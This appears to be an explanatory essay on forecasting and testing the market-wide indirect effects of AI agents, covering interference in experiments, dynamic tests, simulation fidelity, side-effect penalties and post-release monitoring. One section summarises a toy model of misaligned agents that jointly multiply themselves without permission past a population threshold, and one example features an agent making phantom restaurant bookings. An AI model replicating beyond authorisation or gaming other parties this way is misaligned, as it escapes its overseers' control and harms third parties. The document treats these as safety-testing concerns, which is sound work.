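Indirect effects are hard to predict for three reasons. The first is novelty. Nobody has data on how people behave when they know that a system more capable than any before it is operating among them on a large scale. The second is reflexivity, meaning that people respond to being predicted. During the "meme stock" craze, for example, some companies took advantage of investors' inflated expectations by selling them new shares. The third is that there are too many combinations of people, institutions and programs to model. The usual shortcut is to assume that everyone else's behavior is fixed, but this assumption becomes wrong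 as soon as they adapt.

But the same paper describes these adaptations as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". If so, forecasts may still be useful even if the three limits keep them from being exact.

An AI agent's indirect effects are easier to predict when they come about through familiar steps, even if the agent is new. Website owners have spent decades rewriting their pages whenever search engines changed their rankings. A forecaster who knew this could have predicted that sellers would rewrite their pages for shopping agents, as some now do. According to Trivedi and colleagues, Ramchurn and colleagues (2012) found that automated devices on an electricity grid, each responding separately to a price signal, could all switch on together and then all switch off together. Agents that charge electric cars might well do the same, but this finding is not enough to predict how large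 the swings in demand would be.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for reflexivity by including people's reaction in the forecast. The website's forecast of 20,000 is right because people hear it. Including the reaction is harder when people want to prove the forecaster wrong or profit from the forecast. Suppose a coach company announces that it will check every refund claim of £50 or more, because it expects most false claims to be large. Agents will then file false claims for £49.99. But publishing a forecast that they will do so would not make it wrong, since £49.99 is still the most they can claim without a check. Forecasts based on what people would still want to do after hearing them stay accurate longer than forecasts based on habit.

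The number of combinations matters less when many of them have the same result. If each of 100 restaurants either demands a deposit or doesn't, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations. A couple without a credit card mainly needs to know how many restaurants demand one, and that number has only 101 possible values. This simplification fails near a tipping point, as in Granovetter's crowds, where one person's threshold decided whether one person rioted or a hundred did.

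Some decisions need more precise forecasts than others. Suppose a website's operator expects agents to increase traffic by 50% to 300%. If a new server pays for itself once traffic grows by 30%, the operator should buy it. If the server pays for itself only when traffic grows by more than 100%, the forecast is too imprecise to show whether the purchase would pay off.

Trivedi and colleagues' argument is therefore strong against claims to foresee the full chain of reactions, but much weaker against rough forecasts of a few steps. Even so, calling indirect effects "predictable in kind" means only that others will adapt in their own interests. It is often still unclear whether their adaptations will help or harm a third party.

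### The Citrini scenario

A widely read piece about AI agents may have affected the markets it described. The investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah, on February 22, 2026. TechTarget's *Is Citrini Research's dark AI future a given?* summarises its scenario. AI agents do office work more cheaply, so companies lay off staff. The laid-off workers spend less, profits fall, and companies cut costs by using more AI and laying off more people. Unemployment reaches 10.2%.

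The paper's preface called this a scenario, not a prediction, but shares of companies it mentioned, including DoorDash and Mastercard, fell the next day. Some commentators blamed the paper and said investors had behaved like a herd.

The timing suggests that the paper contributed to the fall, but does not show how much. February 22 was a Sunday, so Monday's prices reflected everything investors had learned since Friday. TechTarget also mentions long-standing fears about AI replacing people and concerns that AI shares were overvalued. These could have lowered prices without the paper, or made investors more willing to sell when they read it. A better test would compare the share prices of companies in the paper with those of similar companies it left out. If both groups fell equally, the paper probably had little effect.

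Even if the paper did cause the fall, it did not make the rest of the scenario come true. A lower share price for DoorDash does not by itself put office workers out of a job. The paper could also be self-defeating, because it was meant to get readers to act while "the canary is still alive".

The scenario's most important claim is that its loop has "no natural brake", which in the terms of the ticket example means that e is at least 1. If every 100 layoffs reduced spending enough to cause another 50, an initial 100 layoffs would lead to 200 in total. If every 100 caused another 120, the layoffs would continue until something else stopped them. The story is equally easy to follow in both cases, so a reader can't judge which number is right from how plausible it sounds. Lower prices could leave people with more to spend on other things, which would reduce e.

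### How earlier forecasts turned out

Calvano and colleagues warned in 2020, based on simulations, that pricing programs could learn to collude, and the warning has held up fairly well. The German study of petrol stations supports it, but the stations' software became widely available in 2017, so the simulations did not predict that case.

They did come before the experiments in which language models kept prices high. Trivedi and colleagues also cite work by Lin and colleagues (2025), in which language models that sold several products divided the markets among themselves. A regulator who had read the 2020 paper as a warning about matching prices might have missed this division of markets.

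The warning was much less useful for predicting how large the effect would be, because prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on the number of sellers. Support for the warning also comes mainly from laboratory experiments, since there is still no good field evidence on language models that set prices.

Stack Overflow predicted in 2023 that AI would bring more questions to the site, but the number of questions fell. The company may have been right that there would be more programmers. It overlooked the stronger, opposing effect that programmers could ask the AI instead.

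Economists once overestimated how much the internet would reduce price differences between sellers, forecasting that it would eliminate most of them. The internet did make prices easier to compare, but sellers could respond by making their products or fees harder to compare.

Three cases are far too few to give a success rate, and people are more likely to remember forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong. But in both failures, the forecaster followed a plausible chain from a new technology to its users and gave too little weight to another response that worked against it.

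### What makes an effect easier to predict

Indirect effects are easiest to predict when they depend mostly on a few strong causal links. If an agent files 10,000 refund claims with one coach company, the outcome depends mainly on how that company responds, and a forecaster can ask its managers. If the agent instead files one claim with each of 10,000 companies, each response may be too small to notice, but together they may still raise fares, and a forecaster wouldn't learn this by asking any one company.

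It also helps to know the goals of the people whose reactions produce the indirect effect. For example, anyone who knew the coach company's costs could predict when it would start checking claims. A rival's AI agent would be much harder to predict, because its instructions are secret and may change next week.

Fast feedback lets a forecaster correct mistakes. In the ticket example, the website forecasts 10,000 and then 15,000, and sees turnouts of 15,000 and 17,500. An extra 5,000 in the forecast brought an extra 2,500 people, so e is 0.5 and the turnout will settle at 20,000. Two weeks of data are enough to calculate this, although real turnouts would also vary for other reasons, so the website would need more weeks to be confident. But two weeks of data would show only quick reactions, and not, for example, that fans were gradually giving up on the website because they were tired of the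 rush. Skills, laws and habits change more slowly than prices, so a forecast that works well for a month may fail over several years.

A precedent is most useful when the same mechanism causes the effect in both cases. Household devices that respond to an electricity price can all act at once because they receive the same signal, and so can shopping agents that respond to a discount. Someone who has studied the devices could therefore warn a shop that its stock might sell out in seconds. The devices are a poor guide to what the shop will do next, because the shop can rewrite its product descriptions to attract more agents, which an electricity grid cannot do.

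## Testing before release and measuring afterwards

A firm can test an agent by giving it to some people at random and comparing them with people who don't have it. This comparison can be badly misleading if the two groups compete, because the agent's users may gain at the other group's expense. Researchers learn more by comparing whole markets, but many of the markets where firms release agents have no clear boundaries. The best field evidence comes from studies of a French job-search programme and Airbnb, neither of which involved AI agents.

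### Why an ordinary randomised test misleads

Suppose 200 people want 100 concert tickets, and a researcher gives AI agents to half of them at random. The people with agents get 70 tickets and the others get 30, so people with agents are 40 percentage points more likely to get a ticket. That difference doesn't predict what would happen if everyone had an agent. There would still be 100 tickets for 200 people, so each person would have a 50% chance, the same as if nobody had an agent.

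The problem is interference, which occurs when treating some participants affects the outcomes of others. The people without agents got only 30 tickets because the agents took some that they would otherwise have got. They would have got about 50 if agents didn't exist, so the researcher is wrong to use their result as an estimate of that case.

She could avoid the mistake by running the test in many separate markets and varying the share of people who get agents. The table assumes that a person with an agent is always two and a third times as likely to get a ticket as a person without an agent.

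| Share with agents | Chance with an agent | Chance without | Gap | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50% | – | 50% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 50 points | 50% |
| 50% | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 50% |
| 75% | 58.3% | 25% | 33.3 points | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | – | – | 50% |

An ordinary test in any of the three middle markets would find a large benefit, but a comparison between markets shows that agents do not change how many people get tickets. Let Y₁(s) be the average result for people with agents when a share s of the market has them, and let Y₀(s) be the average for everyone else. Then

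$$Y_1(s)-Y_0(s)=[Y_1(s)-Y_0(0)]+[Y_0(0)-Y_0(s)]$$

The left side is the gap that an ordinary test measures. The first bracket is what users gain compared with a market without agents, and the second is what non-users lose. When half the market uses agents, the gain and the loss are 20 points each. To separate them, the researcher needs Y₀(0), which she can observe only in markets where nobody has an agent.

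Non-users would lose less if the band added a second concert to meet the extra demand. Supply often adjusts a little, so researchers have to measure how much of the gap is a real gain.

A comparison of people with and without an AI tool can easily miss the tool's effects on the wider market. In a study of cover letters, Cui and colleagues compared freelancers who had access to an AI writing tool with freelancers who did not, after the tool had changed the market for both groups. They explain that if those changes affected both groups alike, the comparison measures only the benefit of having access.

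### Job counselling in France

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2013) tested whether job counselling helps some people find work at the expense of others. The French government paid private agencies to counsel graduates under 30 who had struggled to find steady work for at least six months. The agencies earned most of their fee only if a client found a job that lasted.

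The experiment covered 235 local job markets, which the researchers sorted into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly chose which area would offer counselling to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of eligible people. They then chose at random who got the offers in each area. The main results cover 11,806 people who answered a survey eight months later and had not reported having a job at the start.

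In areas with the programme, people who got an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those who didn't, and this is the effect an ordinary test would have found. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas with no programme. Compared with having no programme, the offer therefore made a person only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job, which could easily be due to chance.

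The estimate of displacement is uncertain. It is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level. The researchers found clear displacement among men but not among women, a difference they had not expected and could not fully explain. They also could not show that displacement grew with the share of people who got offers, perhaps because the eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers. Raising the share of these graduates with offers from 25% to 75% changed the share of all young job seekers with offers by less than ten percentage points.

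Displacement was stronger where jobs were scarce, as the researchers' model had predicted. *Job Placement and Displacement*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised evaluations, reports a loss of 7.7 points for people who were not offered counselling in the most competitive job markets. If employers have few vacancies, counselling mostly changes who fills them. AI agents that help people apply for jobs would probably have the same effect.

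Only 35% of the people who got an offer accepted it. Crépon and colleagues estimate that those who accepted were better off, while those who didn't were worse off, as were people who got no offer. An AI company that measured only its active users would miss losses among customers who have its agent but rarely use it.

### Dividing Airbnb into markets

Most people in the French study looked for work near home, so the researchers could treat each area as a separate market. Online markets rarely have such boundaries. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) created boundaries by grouping Airbnb listings that people tended to view in the same search session, since those listings probably compete for the same guests.

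They then compared two experimental designs. In a quarter of the groups, they assigned each listing individually to a higher or lower booking fee. In the rest, they gave every listing in a group the same treatment. The fee changed only for guests of long-standing hosts. If one listing becomes more expensive, some guests book a similar one nearby, so the individual design exaggerates how much a higher fee reduces bookings.

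Using the individual design, the researchers measured a loss of 0.207 bookings per listing, rescaled to protect Airbnb's data. They estimate that 32.6% of this loss came from interference, which leaves about 0.14. The true amount of interference was probably larger, because guests could still switch between groups.

A second experiment changed the prices that Airbnb suggested to hosts, who could ignore the suggestions. The estimated share due to interference was higher, at 54%, but the experiment was too small to rule out that there was none. Tests of AI agents will often have this added difficulty, because people can choose not to use an agent that a company offers them.

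Assigning whole groups also makes an experiment less precise. If everyone in a town has nearly the same outcome, testing 10,000 people in 100 towns is little better than testing 100 people. Better grouping can help. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes a one-week experiment on a job marketplace, where a new grouping method reduced spillover by 56% and increased the sample by 38%. But a week is probably too short to see employers change how they hire.

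When there is only one market, a company can switch an agent on and off on different days, as Google did with its traffic experiment. This works if the effects disappear overnight, but a restaurant that starts to demand deposits because of booking agents will not drop them on days when the agents are switched off.

### Tests against parties that adapt

Companies usually test an agent on fixed tasks before they release it. Trivedi and colleagues describe a test as a pair (D, μ), where D is the set of situations the agent faces and μ is the rule for scoring it. D is fixed in a static test, but in a dynamic test it depends on the agent's policy π, because the other parties change their behaviour in response to that policy.

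Suppose a company tests two booking agents on last year's reservations. The honest agent gets 80% of its users a table, and the other, which makes phantom bookings, gets 90%. The company then repeats the test with simulated restaurants that can demand deposits. After a few rounds the restaurants start demanding them, and the second agent's score falls to 65% while the honest agent's stays at 80%. The first test, in which restaurants couldn't react, would have led the company to release the worse agent.

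The designers of a dynamic test have to specify how the other parties learn and what they can change. For example, a simulated restaurant that can respond to phantom bookings only by overbooking will never ask for a deposit. The designers also have to check these assumptions against how real restaurants behave.

The designers also have to decide how far ahead each party can think. A restaurant might guess how an agent will get around its deposit requirement, and the agent might anticipate that guess, and without a limit this could continue indefinitely.

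Trivedi and colleagues also want designers to name the equilibrium a test is meant to measure, because the same agent could do well if restaurants settle on trusting customers but badly if they settle on deposits. Finally, scores have to be comparable. If one agent scores 85% against trusting restaurants and another scores 80% against suspicious ones, nobody can tell which agent is better. According to Trivedi and colleagues, no existing approach meets all these requirements.

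They list several ways to run such a test, each with its own weakness.

| Method | Who adapts | When it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated market | Programs that play people and firms | They react differently from real people and firms |
| Repeated sessions with people | Participants who return after a break | The study ends before their habits change |
| Adaptive attacks | Attackers that learn from each attempt | Real attackers have other skills or aims |
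| Prediction market | Traders betting on events the agent affects | The traders' incentives differ from those of people the agent will deal with |
| Analysis of past records | Nobody, in the usual form | A new agent would have provoked other reactions |

### How well language models stand in for people

Much of the evidence about AI agents comes from simulated markets, which are quick to run. The main worry when a language model plays an AI agent in these simulations is that newer agents will behave differently. Researchers also have to check that the model acts like a person when it plays one.

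Simulated people often don't behave like real ones. In Ezaki and colleagues' road experiment, AI agents that received a warning crowded together far more than people did, but in Hansen and Lee's trading task, language models copied others less than financial professionals did. Simulated people would therefore herd too much in the first setting and too little in the second, so no single correction would fix both.

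Trivedi and colleagues cite another failure. Akata and colleagues (2025) found that language models in repeated games retaliated without forgiving and failed to coordinate in games that required it. A simulated price war between such models might last longer than a real one.

Language models also learn differently from people. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, explain that a model in a simulation usually adapts only to the text in its current context and may lose that adaptation when it moves to another task. A hotel manager who has lost money to agents for a year might redesign the website, hire someone or sell the hotel. A simulation of a few dozen rounds is unlikely to include such responses.

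Simulations let researchers replay the same interaction with a single instruction changed, which nobody can do with a real market. Simulations also let researchers study groups, which can behave in ways that tests of individuals do not reveal. Ferrarotti and colleagues cite an experiment by Ashery and colleagues (2025) in which groups of agents developed a shared bias that the agents did not have individually.

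Even an accurate simulation of AI buyers leaves out people who shop without an agent. Ning notes that the subscription experiment includes no human responses, so it cannot show what sellers would do in a market with both human and AI buyers. If a researcher added invented human buyers, the results would depend on the behavior the researcher gave them. Ning suggests measuring each group's responses first. The researcher would then have to specify the size of each group, what sellers know about their customers and whether they can charge the groups different prices.

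Two simulations of the same market can also disagree. Huang and Xiao's simulation with rule-following programs predicted a much higher cost to non-users than their simulation with language models, and there is no evidence yet from a real rental market to show which is more accurate.

Researchers could check a simulation by using it to reproduce an experiment with a known result, such as the one in France. If the simulated job seekers displaced one another about as much as the real ones did, the method would be more believable. However, a language model may have been trained on accounts of the French result, so a fair check would need an unpublished experiment.

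### Why small tests can miss thresholds

Some effects appear only above a certain scale. The coach company described earlier would start checking refund claims at about 1,500 a month. A firm that tested its agents with 500 claims would see the company pay them all, and would not find out what happens at 10,000.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, study a more alarming threshold, in the number of agents itself. Their model concerns misaligned agents, meaning agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend, which work together to add more agents to their group without permission. The population changes at the rate

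$$\frac{dN}{dt}=\frac{N[\kappa p(N)-\mu]}{\tau}$$

N is the number of active agents, and p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt to add more succeeds. A successful attempt adds an average of κ new agents for each existing one. During each attempt, which lasts a time τ, a fraction μ of the agents stop working or get shut down. The group grows if κp(N) is greater than μ.

If agents worked alone, the chance of success would not depend on how many there were, so a large group would grow or shrink at the same percentage rate as a small one. Cooperation changes this because a larger group can try more approaches and share what it learns. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls as a power of the group's size:

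$$p(N)=1-(1-p_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here p₀ is the success rate that testers measured with N₀ agents, and β is how much the group gains from cooperation. Suppose κ is 0.5, μ is 0.1, and ten agents succeed 5% of the time. If β is 0.1, then p(N) = 1 − 0.95(N/10)^(−0.1).

| Agents | Chance of success | Change per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0% | −7.5% |
| 20 | 11.4% | −4.3% |
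| 40 | 17.3% | −1.4% |
| 56 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 100 | 24.5% | +2.3% |
| 1,000 | 40.1% | +10.0% |

The threshold is about 56 agents, where the chance of success p(N) is 20% and κp(N) equals μ. A laboratory that tested 10, 20 and 40 agents would see the population shrink every time, but the same agents would multiply if it released 100. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

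The laboratory could try to calculate the threshold from its small tests, but the result depends heavily on β. If β were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the threshold would be about 311 agents, and if it were 0.2, about 24. With 20 agents, the success rates for β values of 0.05 and 0.1 are close, at 8.2% and 11.4%, and telling them apart reliably would take hundreds of trials.

Crawley and Tanaka give an example in which 16 agents appear safe, but the threshold is about 463. OpenAI's published data on groups of agents doing cybersecurity tasks also stop at 16 agents, although the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

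This is a toy model, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing group of agents is near a threshold. The model assumes that resources never run out and that agents in a large group are no more likely to be caught than agents in a small one. If defenders noticed larger groups more easily and μ rose to 0.13 at 100 agents, the group in the table would shrink instead of growing. The power law is also an assumption, since nobody has measured p(N) for this task.

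Crawley and Tanaka's practical advice is sound, even if their numbers are unreliable. They recommend "population pacing", in which laboratories gradually add agents to a controlled environment and measure how the group's abilities change. Laboratories would have to repeat these measurements for each new model, because a more capable model could have a lower threshold.

### Agents that try to limit their side effects

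Developers can also try to build agents that leave other people's options open. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty for making situations harder to reach. If x is the current situation and x′ is the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(x';s)-R(x;s),\,0\big)$$

S is the set of all possible situations, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. Suppose there are ten situations, and the agent could still reach all of them if it did nothing. If it pushes a box into a corner and can then reach only six, the penalty is 0.4. In small grid worlds, agents with a suitable version of this penalty took a longer route to avoid trapping the box.

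Alexander Turner and colleagues used a related penalty for actions that change the agent's ability to achieve goals other than its own. In 2020 they tested it in SafeLife, a game with patterns of cells that grow and die. Preserving the agent's ability to achieve just one randomly chosen goal was enough to prevent many side effects, and the agent could still complete its task.

Both penalties protect the agent's own options, which may not be the ones other people need. In "Be Considerate" (2022), Parisa Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for what others could still achieve after it acted. In simplified form, the agent maximises

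$$\text{own reward}+\alpha\times\text{others' expected future reward}$$

where α is how much weight it gives to others. In small simulated worlds, these agents accepted some extra cost so that others could complete their own tasks.

A booking agent could use the same rule. Suppose its user gains 5 if the agent holds two extra tables while she decides where to eat. Holding them lowers each of 40 other diners' chance of getting a table by one percentage point. A table is worth 10 to each of those diners, so they lose 4 in total. The agent would hold the tables if α were 1, but not if α were 2.

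This calculation includes only the direct effect on the other diners. It leaves out what happens when the restaurants start demanding deposits next month and a couple without a credit card can no longer book. To include such effects, the agent would have to predict how the restaurants would react, which is difficult. In the small test worlds, researchers could calculate or simulate the consequences of each action, and the other parties did not change the rules.

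Another problem is that restaurants react to what all the copies do together, so an agent that considered only the effect of its own extra bookings would detect no harm. The developer would need to penalise the policy that all the copies share instead of each copy's separate action.

A penalty for side effects can also encourage an agent to interfere with people. In one of Krakovna's test worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who is about to eat it. If the penalty applies to any change from the starting situation, the agent has a reason to take the sushi away. A shopping agent with a similar penalty might preserve a seller's hidden fees because cancelling them would reduce the seller's options, so someone has to decide whose options the penalty should protect.

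### Staged release, monitoring and halts

No test before release will catch everything, so companies and regulators also need ways to notice harm afterwards. The main methods differ in what they can detect and how soon.

| Method | What it can detect | Likely delay | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Reactions that begin at the current scale | Weeks or months per stage | Higher thresholds and slow changes |
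| Monitoring non-users | Losses among people who never deal with the agent | Months | The cause, if there is no comparison group |
| Market-wide halt | Sudden changes in prices or other live data | Seconds or minutes after the change starts | Gradual harm |

A staged release is more informative if it covers everyone in an area. Suppose a company has 10 million customers and wants to start with 100,000. If it picks them at random across the country, only about 1% of its customers in each city will have agents, and restaurants will have little reason to react. If it picks every customer in one city, the restaurants there will face something much closer to a full release. Using several cities and comparing them with similar cities without the agents would help rule out other causes of any changes.

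The speed of each stage matters too, because organisations adapt slowly. A company that doubles its users every week could reach the whole country before it sees how restaurants in the first city respond.

Monitoring non-users can reveal harm that a company's records leave out. Researchers could call randomly chosen restaurants and record how often they get a table. They would need about 2,900 calls before the release and another 2,900 afterwards to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%. Calls in cities without the agent would help to show whether the agent caused the change.

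Timing affects what monitoring finds. In France, the counselling programme's benefits had disappeared by the 12-month follow-up survey. Someone who checked only then would have missed the temporary gains and losses, while someone who stopped at eight months might have thought they would last.

Market-wide halts act fastest, but only after something has visibly gone wrong. During the crash of May 6, 2010, an automatic pause stopped trading in E-mini contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. By then, most of the fall had happened. Breeden's proposed "kill switch" would have the same limitation, though it could prevent a fall from getting worse.

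A halt works best when the harm ends once trading stops. It would not make restaurants drop their deposits or bring back experts who have left a forum. Trivedi and colleagues connect this with the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that people often cannot see a technology's harm clearly until the technology is too widespread to change easily. Monitoring can shorten that delay only if researchers start before the release, because they cannot later measure how often callers used to get a table.
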